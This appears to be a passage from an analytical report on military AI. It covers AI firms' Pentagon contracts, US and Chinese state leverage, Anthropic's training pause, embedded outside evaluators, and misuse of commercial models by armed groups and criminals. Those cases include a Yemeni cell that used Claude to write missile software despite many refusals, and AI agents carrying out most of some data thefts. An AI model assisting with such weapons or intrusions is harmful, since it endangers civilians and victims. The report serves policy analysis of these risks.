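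| Firm | General permission | Limits on surveillance and weapons | Means of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms it offered) | Most lawful uses | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare | The contract |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans; no directing of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | Cloud-only access, its own safety filters and staff with security clearances |
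| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Not intended for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | No veto; Google adjusts its filters at the government's request |
| xAI | All lawful uses | None reported | None reported |

OpenAI's limits resemble Anthropic's, but a weapon that complied with the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons would probably also comply with OpenAI's contract. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes cannot loosen it. This has become more important since Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June.

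The surveillance clause was originally weaker. OpenAI renegotiated it within days, after criticism from users and its own staff. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the first version had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The speed of the change suggests that the Pentagon could accept a written limit on surveillance if the company also accepted the Pentagon's general principle of lawful use.

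The comparison also weakens the government's security argument. OpenAI runs its own filters on a model it hosts in the cloud, while Anthropic's military version of Claude had no safeguard that could intervene. If the Pentagon were really concerned that a supplier could interfere with a model, OpenAI's arrangement should worry it at least as much. The Pentagon seems to have objected mainly to a company's claim that it could forbid lawful uses.

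Staff at the competing firms were less compliant than their employers. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, as did retired senior officers and a group of investors. More than 600 Google employees signed a letter against classified military work, but the company went ahead. A larger protest in 2018 had ended a contract. By 2026 a firm that withdrew could expect a competitor to replace it immediately, and firms had seen the government punish one that refused.

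### American and Chinese powers over firms

China's government can demand more from its companies than the American government can, although the two have many of the same legal tools.

| Power | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| To compel | The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic but did not | A 2017 law obliges organisations to assist intelligence work; a 2010 law lets the state requisition civilian resources for defence |
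| To exclude or punish | Supply-chain designations and bans on federal purchases | Regulators can halt a share listing, order a restructuring or remove an app from sale |
| To restrict exports | Licences, and orders covering particular models | Licences; a wider list of AI technologies proposed in October 2026 |
| A firm's remedies | Lawsuits, public criticism, support from other firms | Private lobbying; lawsuits over national security have little prospect |

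The greatest difference is in how a firm can resist. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the authorities stopped his payments company, Ant, from going ahead with what would have been the largest share listing in history. Ant had to restructure, and Ma later gave up control of it. The regulators had real concerns about Ant's lending, so the speech may not have been the only cause. But Ma had no court like Lin's in which to test their motives, and he mostly stayed out of public view for a long time afterwards.

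American courts have even protected a Chinese firm from the Pentagon. In 2021 a judge blocked the Pentagon from listing the phone maker Xiaomi as a military company, and the Pentagon removed Xiaomi from the list. But the drone maker DJI lost a similar case in 2025.

Export controls give American firms less room to resist. In February, Anthropic defied the Pentagon over its terms of sale. In June, as Gunitsky recounts, it obeyed the Commerce Department's export order by shutting off its two most advanced models for everyone. The order shows how quickly the government can halt a firm's sales to Americans, even with a rule aimed only at foreigners.

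By contrast, China's commerce ministry published a draft list on 16 October 2026 of 23 AI technologies that would need export licences, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that firms must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

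China's proposed rules would leave foreigners' online access alone, a few months after the United States cut it off. The comparison is uneven because the American order was temporary and covered two models, while the Chinese rules would be permanent and general. Commercial position may matter more than whether a state is democratic or authoritarian. Chinese firms are trying to win foreign users from American competitors, so Beijing has an interest in keeping access open.

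### Whether Chinese firms refuse

No public record shows a Chinese AI firm refusing a request from the Chinese military. The closest cases involve drones and robots. In April 2022 the drone maker DJI suspended sales in both Russia and Ukraine, saying it did not want anyone to use its products to cause harm. Both armies kept flying DJI drones bought through intermediaries. Withholding drones from foreign armies is much less risky for a Chinese company than refusing a request from China's own military.

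In October 2022 the Chinese company Unitree joined Boston Dynamics and four other robot makers in pledging not to arm their general-purpose robots. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers on an exercise with a rifle-carrying robot dog that looked like one of Unitree's. Unitree has said it does not sell to the PLA. An army can buy a commercial robot through a dealer and add the rifle itself, so the pledge may have had no effect even if Unitree meant it.

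Fear of punishment is one obvious explanation for the absence of reported refusals. Another is that some executives support the military's goals, while others want the subsidies and sales. A firm that dislikes military work can also choose not to bid, which nobody would report, and censorship would hide many open refusals.

Open release is another possible explanation. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so the PLA can download them without signing a contract or giving the firm a chance to refuse. American firms that publish weights lose control in the same way. The licence for Meta's Llama models prohibited military use, but Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers with links to the PLA had built a military chatbot on one of them. Meta called the use unauthorised but could do little else. A few days later, it allowed American defence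 agencies to use Llama.

### Pauses and outside evaluators as signals

Some firms also try to influence the AI race by showing restraint. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that smaller-scale research would continue. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

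The practical effect appears small. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. One firm's delay cannot slow its competitors, and its own researchers keep working.

The delay can be a strong signal even if it has little effect on the world, because its strength depends on how much Anthropic loses by waiting. Six weeks is a long time in an industry where the best model changes every few months. But outsiders cannot measure the loss, since Anthropic can sell the idle computing power to customers or use it for other research. A company whose data centre was behind schedule could also announce the same delay and give the same reasons. The signal would be more informative if Anthropic had committed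 in advance to conditions that would trigger a pause, and if outsiders could check the original schedule.

Embedded evaluators might eventually do that checking. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

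These arrangements make it harder for a firm to hide a dangerous result, because several outsiders would have to keep quiet too. Anthropic's arrangement seems stronger, since OpenAI can ask evaluators to postpone publication. But both companies chose their evaluators and could presumably end the arrangements, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government examiners.

The more serious limitation for strategic competition is that the firms have announced no evaluator access to classified systems, which matter most to a planner in Beijing. Foreigners could not learn from even a perfect report on a commercial model how the Pentagon had configured it. Anthropic's limits did not bind the US government either, since the Pentagon found another supplier on the day it broke with the company. A rival state therefore should not infer from a firm's restraint that the United States will be restrained.

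### Naming state hackers

Firms also send signals when they publicly accuse governments of hacking. The American security company Mandiant set the pattern in 2013 by tracing a long espionage campaign to a PLA unit in Shanghai. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with AI carrying out 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Beijing rejected the accusation. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces others needed to check its claim.

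A company can publicly accuse a foreign state of cyberattacks without revealing a government's intelligence sources, which makes its reports useful to its home government. Many of these reports accuse rivals of the company's home country. American firms mostly name China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, while the Chinese company Qihoo 360 has accused the CIA and the National Security Agency. The accusations can still be true, since firms mainly see attacks on their own customers, who are often in friendly countries.

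In 2021 Google exposed a set of software flaws that hackers were exploiting. *MIT Technology Review* later reported that the hackers worked for a Western government, a US ally, on a counterterrorism operation. Google showed some independence by fixing and publishing the flaws, which disrupted the operation, but it did not name the government.

### Firms as independent powers

The political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021 that the largest technology companies had become geopolitical actors that rival states. Stephen Walt replied in *Foreign Policy* that states still control territory, police and the law. The record on military AI mostly supports Walt. AI firms need government permission to build data centres and power plants. The most advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan that depend on American and Dutch equipment, and the US government decides which countries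 may buy them. Governments are also becoming part-owners of technology companies. In August 2025, the United States took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel.

Direct military contracts are a weaker form of dependence, since Anthropic could afford to lose its own. Anthropic was more vulnerable to the government's power over the company's other customers and over who may use its models. It is unclear how long the company could have held out without Lin's injunction.

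Bremmer's view fits best where a firm has something nobody else can provide. In April 2026, while the government was in court defending its designation of Anthropic, White House officials met Amodei to discuss cooperation on Mythos, a new model with unusual cyber-security abilities. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. Agencies that could replace Claude for summarising documents evidently did not want to do without Mythos. Such an advantage may be brief, because competitors have repeatedly caught up with the leading model within months.

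Firms look most independent when they deal with small or weak states. In 2022 Ukraine could not sue Musk, threaten his other customers or find an alternative to Starlink, whereas the Pentagon could at least sign a contract that gave it a say. But a firm's home government can also use the firm's leverage over a foreign state. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting Ukraine off from Starlink if it did not agree to a minerals deal. Musk denied the report.

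## How armed groups, proxies and criminal networks use AI

Armed groups and criminals use some of the same commercial AI models as governments, but without a contract and usually against the supplier's rules. These groups differ from one another mainly in what they want and where they get their tools. An independent armed group fights for territory or power and mostly buys or builds its own weapons. A proxy has its own goals, but a foreign state gives it weapons, money or training in return for influence. A criminal network wants money and buys or steals what it needs.

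A drone uses AI only when software takes over some of the pilot's work, such as recognising a target. A drone that a pilot steers by live video is a remote-controlled aircraft, however accurate it is, but news reports often treat it as AI too.

### Armed groups that supply themselves

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the Islamist group that led the overthrow of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, in December 2024, had been making drones since 2019. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites reporting that Ukraine also sent HTS about 150 first-person-view (FPV) drones and 20 experienced operators, though this aid played only a modest role. The paper's account of the case describes no use of AI, but it shows that even a fairly independent group may take help from a state when their interests coincide.

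Most documented uses of AI by armed groups are for propaganda. SITE Intelligence Group, which monitors extremist media, has reported that Islamic State supporters use AI to translate messages quickly into several languages. A September 2025 survey by David Wells, cited by Kempkey and colleagues, found no public case in which generative AI gave terrorists an ability they could not easily have gained elsewhere. Several people who attacked American targets in 2025 had used AI while planning, but there is little evidence that it made their attacks more effective. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these findings may be out of date.

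### Hezbollah's piloted drones

Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that Iran has armed since the 1980s, attacked Israel on 2 March 2026, days after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Later that month it released its first video of a fibre-optic drone striking an Israeli tank. A human pilot steers the drone through the cable, as with fibre-optic drones in Ukraine, according to Long War Journal's *Israeli forces face challenges as Hezbollah ramps up use of FPV drones* (2026). The drones can therefore withstand jamming without the AI guidance that some Ukrainian drones use.

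*Frustrating Israel, fiber-optic killer drone technology has arrived in southern Lebanon* (Stracquadanio, 2026) reports that Hezbollah's fiber-optic drones cost $300 to $400 each and that the group appears to make them locally with 3D printers and civilian electronics. The price comes from a military expert close to Hezbollah, which has an interest in looking self-sufficient. Alma Center's *Hezbollah’s Ongoing Effort to Build Up Its Drone Force*, an Israeli analysis, counts 1,163 Hezbollah attacks between 17 April and 20 June 2026. Of these, 637, or about ten a day, used drones, mostly FPV models. If each drone attack had used a single $400 drone, the drones would have cost about $255,000 in total.

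Hezbollah seems to be limited less by the price of a drone than by how many it can field and how well it integrates them. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Hezbollah’s Pivot to FPV Drones Requires Israeli Overmatch* (2026), problems with scale and integration have probably kept the drones from having serious operational or strategic effects. By comparison, Ukraine planned to buy more than 12,000 FPV drones a day in 2025.

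### A weapons cell in northern Yemen

The best-documented case of armed actors in Yemen using AI is a cell that used Anthropic's model Claude in place of human software engineers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the cell had three weapons programmes, including a guided rocket and a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres. One copy of Claude wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code.

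Claude refused many of the requests but not all. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, and within hours the engineers were asking Claude what had gone wrong, which suggests the test had failed. Anthropic found no evidence that the cell had put a working weapon into service. The case shows substantial use of AI in designing a weapon, but it does not show that AI chose anyone's targets.

*AI Is Reshaping the Yemen Battlefield*, from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, notes that Anthropic did not attribute the cell to the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls northern Yemen. A programme to build long-range missiles there would be hard to run without the Houthis' consent, but they could consent to it without directing it. Only Anthropic can see the full evidence, and it cannot see what the cell did with other companies' models.

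### What Iran gains and what it controls

Even without AI, proxies extend Iran's reach and give it some deniability. Hezbollah operates on Israel's border, and the Houthis can fire on ships heading for the Suez Canal. In September 2019 the Houthis claimed responsibility for an attack that briefly halved Saudi oil production. The United States blamed Iran, which denied responsibility, and UN investigators later concluded that the Houthis had not launched the attack. Few governments believed Iran's denial, but it gave those that wanted to avoid a war a reason not to retaliate.

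Black and colleagues expected a sponsor that controls a proxy's algorithms to gain a stronger hold over the proxy. There is no public evidence that Iran controls Hezbollah or the Houthis in this way, and what is known about their drones suggests that its hold has weakened. Wolf-Christian Paes of the International Institute for Strategic Studies told the German broadcaster DW that the word "proxies" is misleading because it implies that Tehran commands these groups. Iran used to send them complete drones, but they now build their own from Iranian designs, with most parts coming from other countries.

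UN investigators found sanctions fairly ineffective at stopping the Houthis from buying equipment, according to The Maritime Executive's *UN Report Details Houthis' Attack Capabilities* (2025). The Houthis may also have become suppliers. The Yemeni outlet South24 Center says the same investigators reported growing cooperation between the Houthis and al-Shabaab, an armed group in Somalia. Somali forces have seized drones on their way from Yemen.

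Hezbollah had to become more self-reliant when Assad's fall disrupted its supply line through Syria. Iran may still have passed on tactics it learned from Russia, as the analyst Samuel Bendett suggested to Stracquadanio. An armed group keeps the skills a sponsor has taught it, even if the sponsor withdraws its support.

Software would give a sponsor leverage over a proxy that needed frequent updates and could not write them itself. For example, a drone that recognises vehicles might need retraining whenever the enemy changes its camouflage, while a drone piloted through a cable does not. Iran's influence over its proxies therefore probably depends less on software than on money, long-range missiles and intelligence, which are harder to replace.

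A sponsor that gives its proxies independence can more easily deny responsibility for them, but it finds it harder to make peace on their behalf. If Iran cannot disable Hezbollah's drones, for example, it cannot convincingly promise to do so. Arab News' *Evolving drone war in southern Lebanon clouds Iran peace prospects* describes how the fighting in Lebanon complicated talks between Washington and Tehran.

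Anthropic, an American company, banned the weapons cell's accounts, but the engineers had already built a set of simulation tools that worked offline. Similarly, a state that supplied AI to a proxy could refuse further help but could not recover code the proxy had already copied.

The United States probably has more leverage over its partner in the Yemen conflict. AGSI cites a CNN report that 100 to 200 American personnel are in Saudi Arabia to support the Saudi campaign against the Houthis. They have given Saudi forces a real-time targeting tool that officials compared to Maven, the American targeting system. The wider effort relies on classified intelligence and satellite imagery, so Washington could presumably make the tool much less useful by withholding them. Although Saudi Arabia is a rich state and not a proxy, it may depend more on its patron's software than Hezbollah does.

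### Cartels and data thieves

Mexican cartels have adopted drones quickly, but there is no sign that AI drove this. According to figures that Kempkey and colleagues cite, cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. In 2025 the press reported that people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly FPV drones. But the cartels did not need that war to learn the basics, because the steepest growth in attacks, from 2020 to 2021, came before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022.

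AI plays a much larger role in data theft. Anthropic disrupted several operations by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. It also stole login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. In another case, the thieves went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

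People still chose the targets, and criminals ran similar schemes before AI. Anthropic believes that AI made these schemes faster and larger, which is plausible, but it had no comparable gang working without AI for comparison. It also selected its most notable cases, so they do not show how common such attacks are. The company's examples of misuse also include fraud, such as a network of fake dating apps.

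### How these actors differ from states

| Case | Documented role of AI | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| HTS drones | None | Built and piloted them |
| Hezbollah's fibre-optic drones | None | Steered them by live video |
| Weapons cell in Yemen | Wrote and reviewed software | Set the goals and test-fired a rocket |
| Mexican cartels' drones | None | Probably piloted them |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Carried out most of some thefts | Chose victims and demanded payment |

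AI helped most with tasks done entirely on computers. A data thief needs no explosives, launch site or test range, and can try again within minutes of a failure. AI may therefore strengthen criminal networks sooner than it strengthens armed groups.

None of these cases shows AI helping leaders choose their goals. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that AI might one day help armed groups find partners and coordinate attacks, or help a state quickly build the kind of proxy network that took Iran four decades to develop. They are less confident in this forecast than in their others about terrorism, and they know of no case in which AI has made such coordination possible.

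Armed groups can adopt new tools quickly because they have no procurement office and few lawyers. Groups that depend on local people for recruits and shelter still have reasons to avoid indiscriminate killing. Armed groups are also not always fast. Hezbollah's first video of a fibre-optic drone came about two years after such drones appeared in Ukraine. A ceasefire with Israel from November 2024 may explain part of the delay, because Hezbollah had less need for them.

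These actors partly make up for their shortages by borrowing or stealing. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used an AI access key stolen from one victim for about three weeks, so they needed no computing power of their own. Small teams can also use public training data. Anthropic describes a group of Russian freelancers, apparently not part of the state, who trained software on Ukrainian combat footage while trying to build a swarm of drones that could select and attack people without human approval. They tested the system in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards, but there is no evidence that the system flew in combat.

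Armed groups can get AI tools more easily than a test range or a secure supply of parts. A state can fire dozens of rockets and measure why each one missed, while the Yemeni cell had to work from a failed launch with a chatbot's help. Companies can also close accounts, although groups avoid this risk if they run freely downloadable models on their own machines. Autonomous targeting by armed groups therefore remains a forecast. Whether it happens depends increasingly on hardware and testing, because small teams can now get much of the software written.

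Publicizing weapons can help a weak actor more than a strong one. Hezbollah publishes videos of its drone strikes, which can impress supporters and frighten Israeli soldiers even if the drones change little on the battlefield. It can leave out the misses, and viewers cannot easily tell whether a pilot or a computer steered the drone. Unlike a state that reveals how its targeting software works, Hezbollah loses little by showing its drones, because Israel cannot jam their control cable even when it knows about it.

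Criminals also rely on display, publishing stolen data to prove that their threats are real. One group claimed it could control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Criminals' promises to delete stolen data are much less believable than their threats, because a victim who pays cannot check whether they have kept a copy. AI also makes it harder to tell who is behind an attack. Anthropic warns that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign that a state is responsible, so a government might blame a rival state for a gang's work, or a state might more easily disguise its own attack as a gang's.

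### What smaller wars teach larger powers

Kempkey and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated too much on war between great powers. Their category of "non-great-power conflict" covers civil wars, proxy wars and any war in which at least one side is not a great power. They argue that these wars matter partly because they are testing grounds for military AI. Fighting speeds up its development and spread, and larger powers then compete to match what they have seen, which could make war between those powers more likely.

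They think such wars almost certainly speed up the technology's development. Their main example is Ukraine, where both armies have developed AI while fighting. They also describe how China, Russia, Iran and North Korea share lessons. China supplies an estimated 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to build Iranian-designed Shahed drones in Russia. Lessons from the Shaheds' use in Ukraine then improve the weapons that Iran gives to the Houthis and Hezbollah. The United States has also learned from Iran, as its LUCAS drone shows.

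The link to great-power war is much weaker. Competition could raise the risk if leaders believed that AI favours whoever strikes first, or if AI left them less time to think in a crisis. But in Ukraine cheap drones have inflicted very heavy losses on massed armoured attacks, which suggests an advantage for defenders. Arms races do not reliably lead to war, and some scholars doubt that military AI spending is high enough to count as an arms race. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that the added risk is plausible but possibly modest.

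History offers little help in estimating the risk that a proxy war will escalate into a direct war between major powers. The Cold War included dozens of proxy wars, and none became a direct war between the superpowers. But if there were 50 such wars and each carried an independent 6 per cent risk of escalation, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance that none escalated. The record therefore rules out a very high risk per war but cannot distinguish a small risk from a negligible one. Kempkey and colleagues think that slow decisions and good communication kept the risk low, and that AI could speed up decisions and make communication worse.

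Their probability ratings measure confidence that a risk will rise, not how much it will rise. They also do not estimate the risk of great-power conflict, so they cannot show that smaller wars are nearly as important. Their strongest evidence comes from Ukraine, where a great power is fighting and governments pay for much of the development. On armed groups and cartels, they acknowledge that what has spread so far is "human skill, not AI knowledge". A great power studying Hezbollah's campaign would currently learn more about cables, nets and pilot training than about AI.
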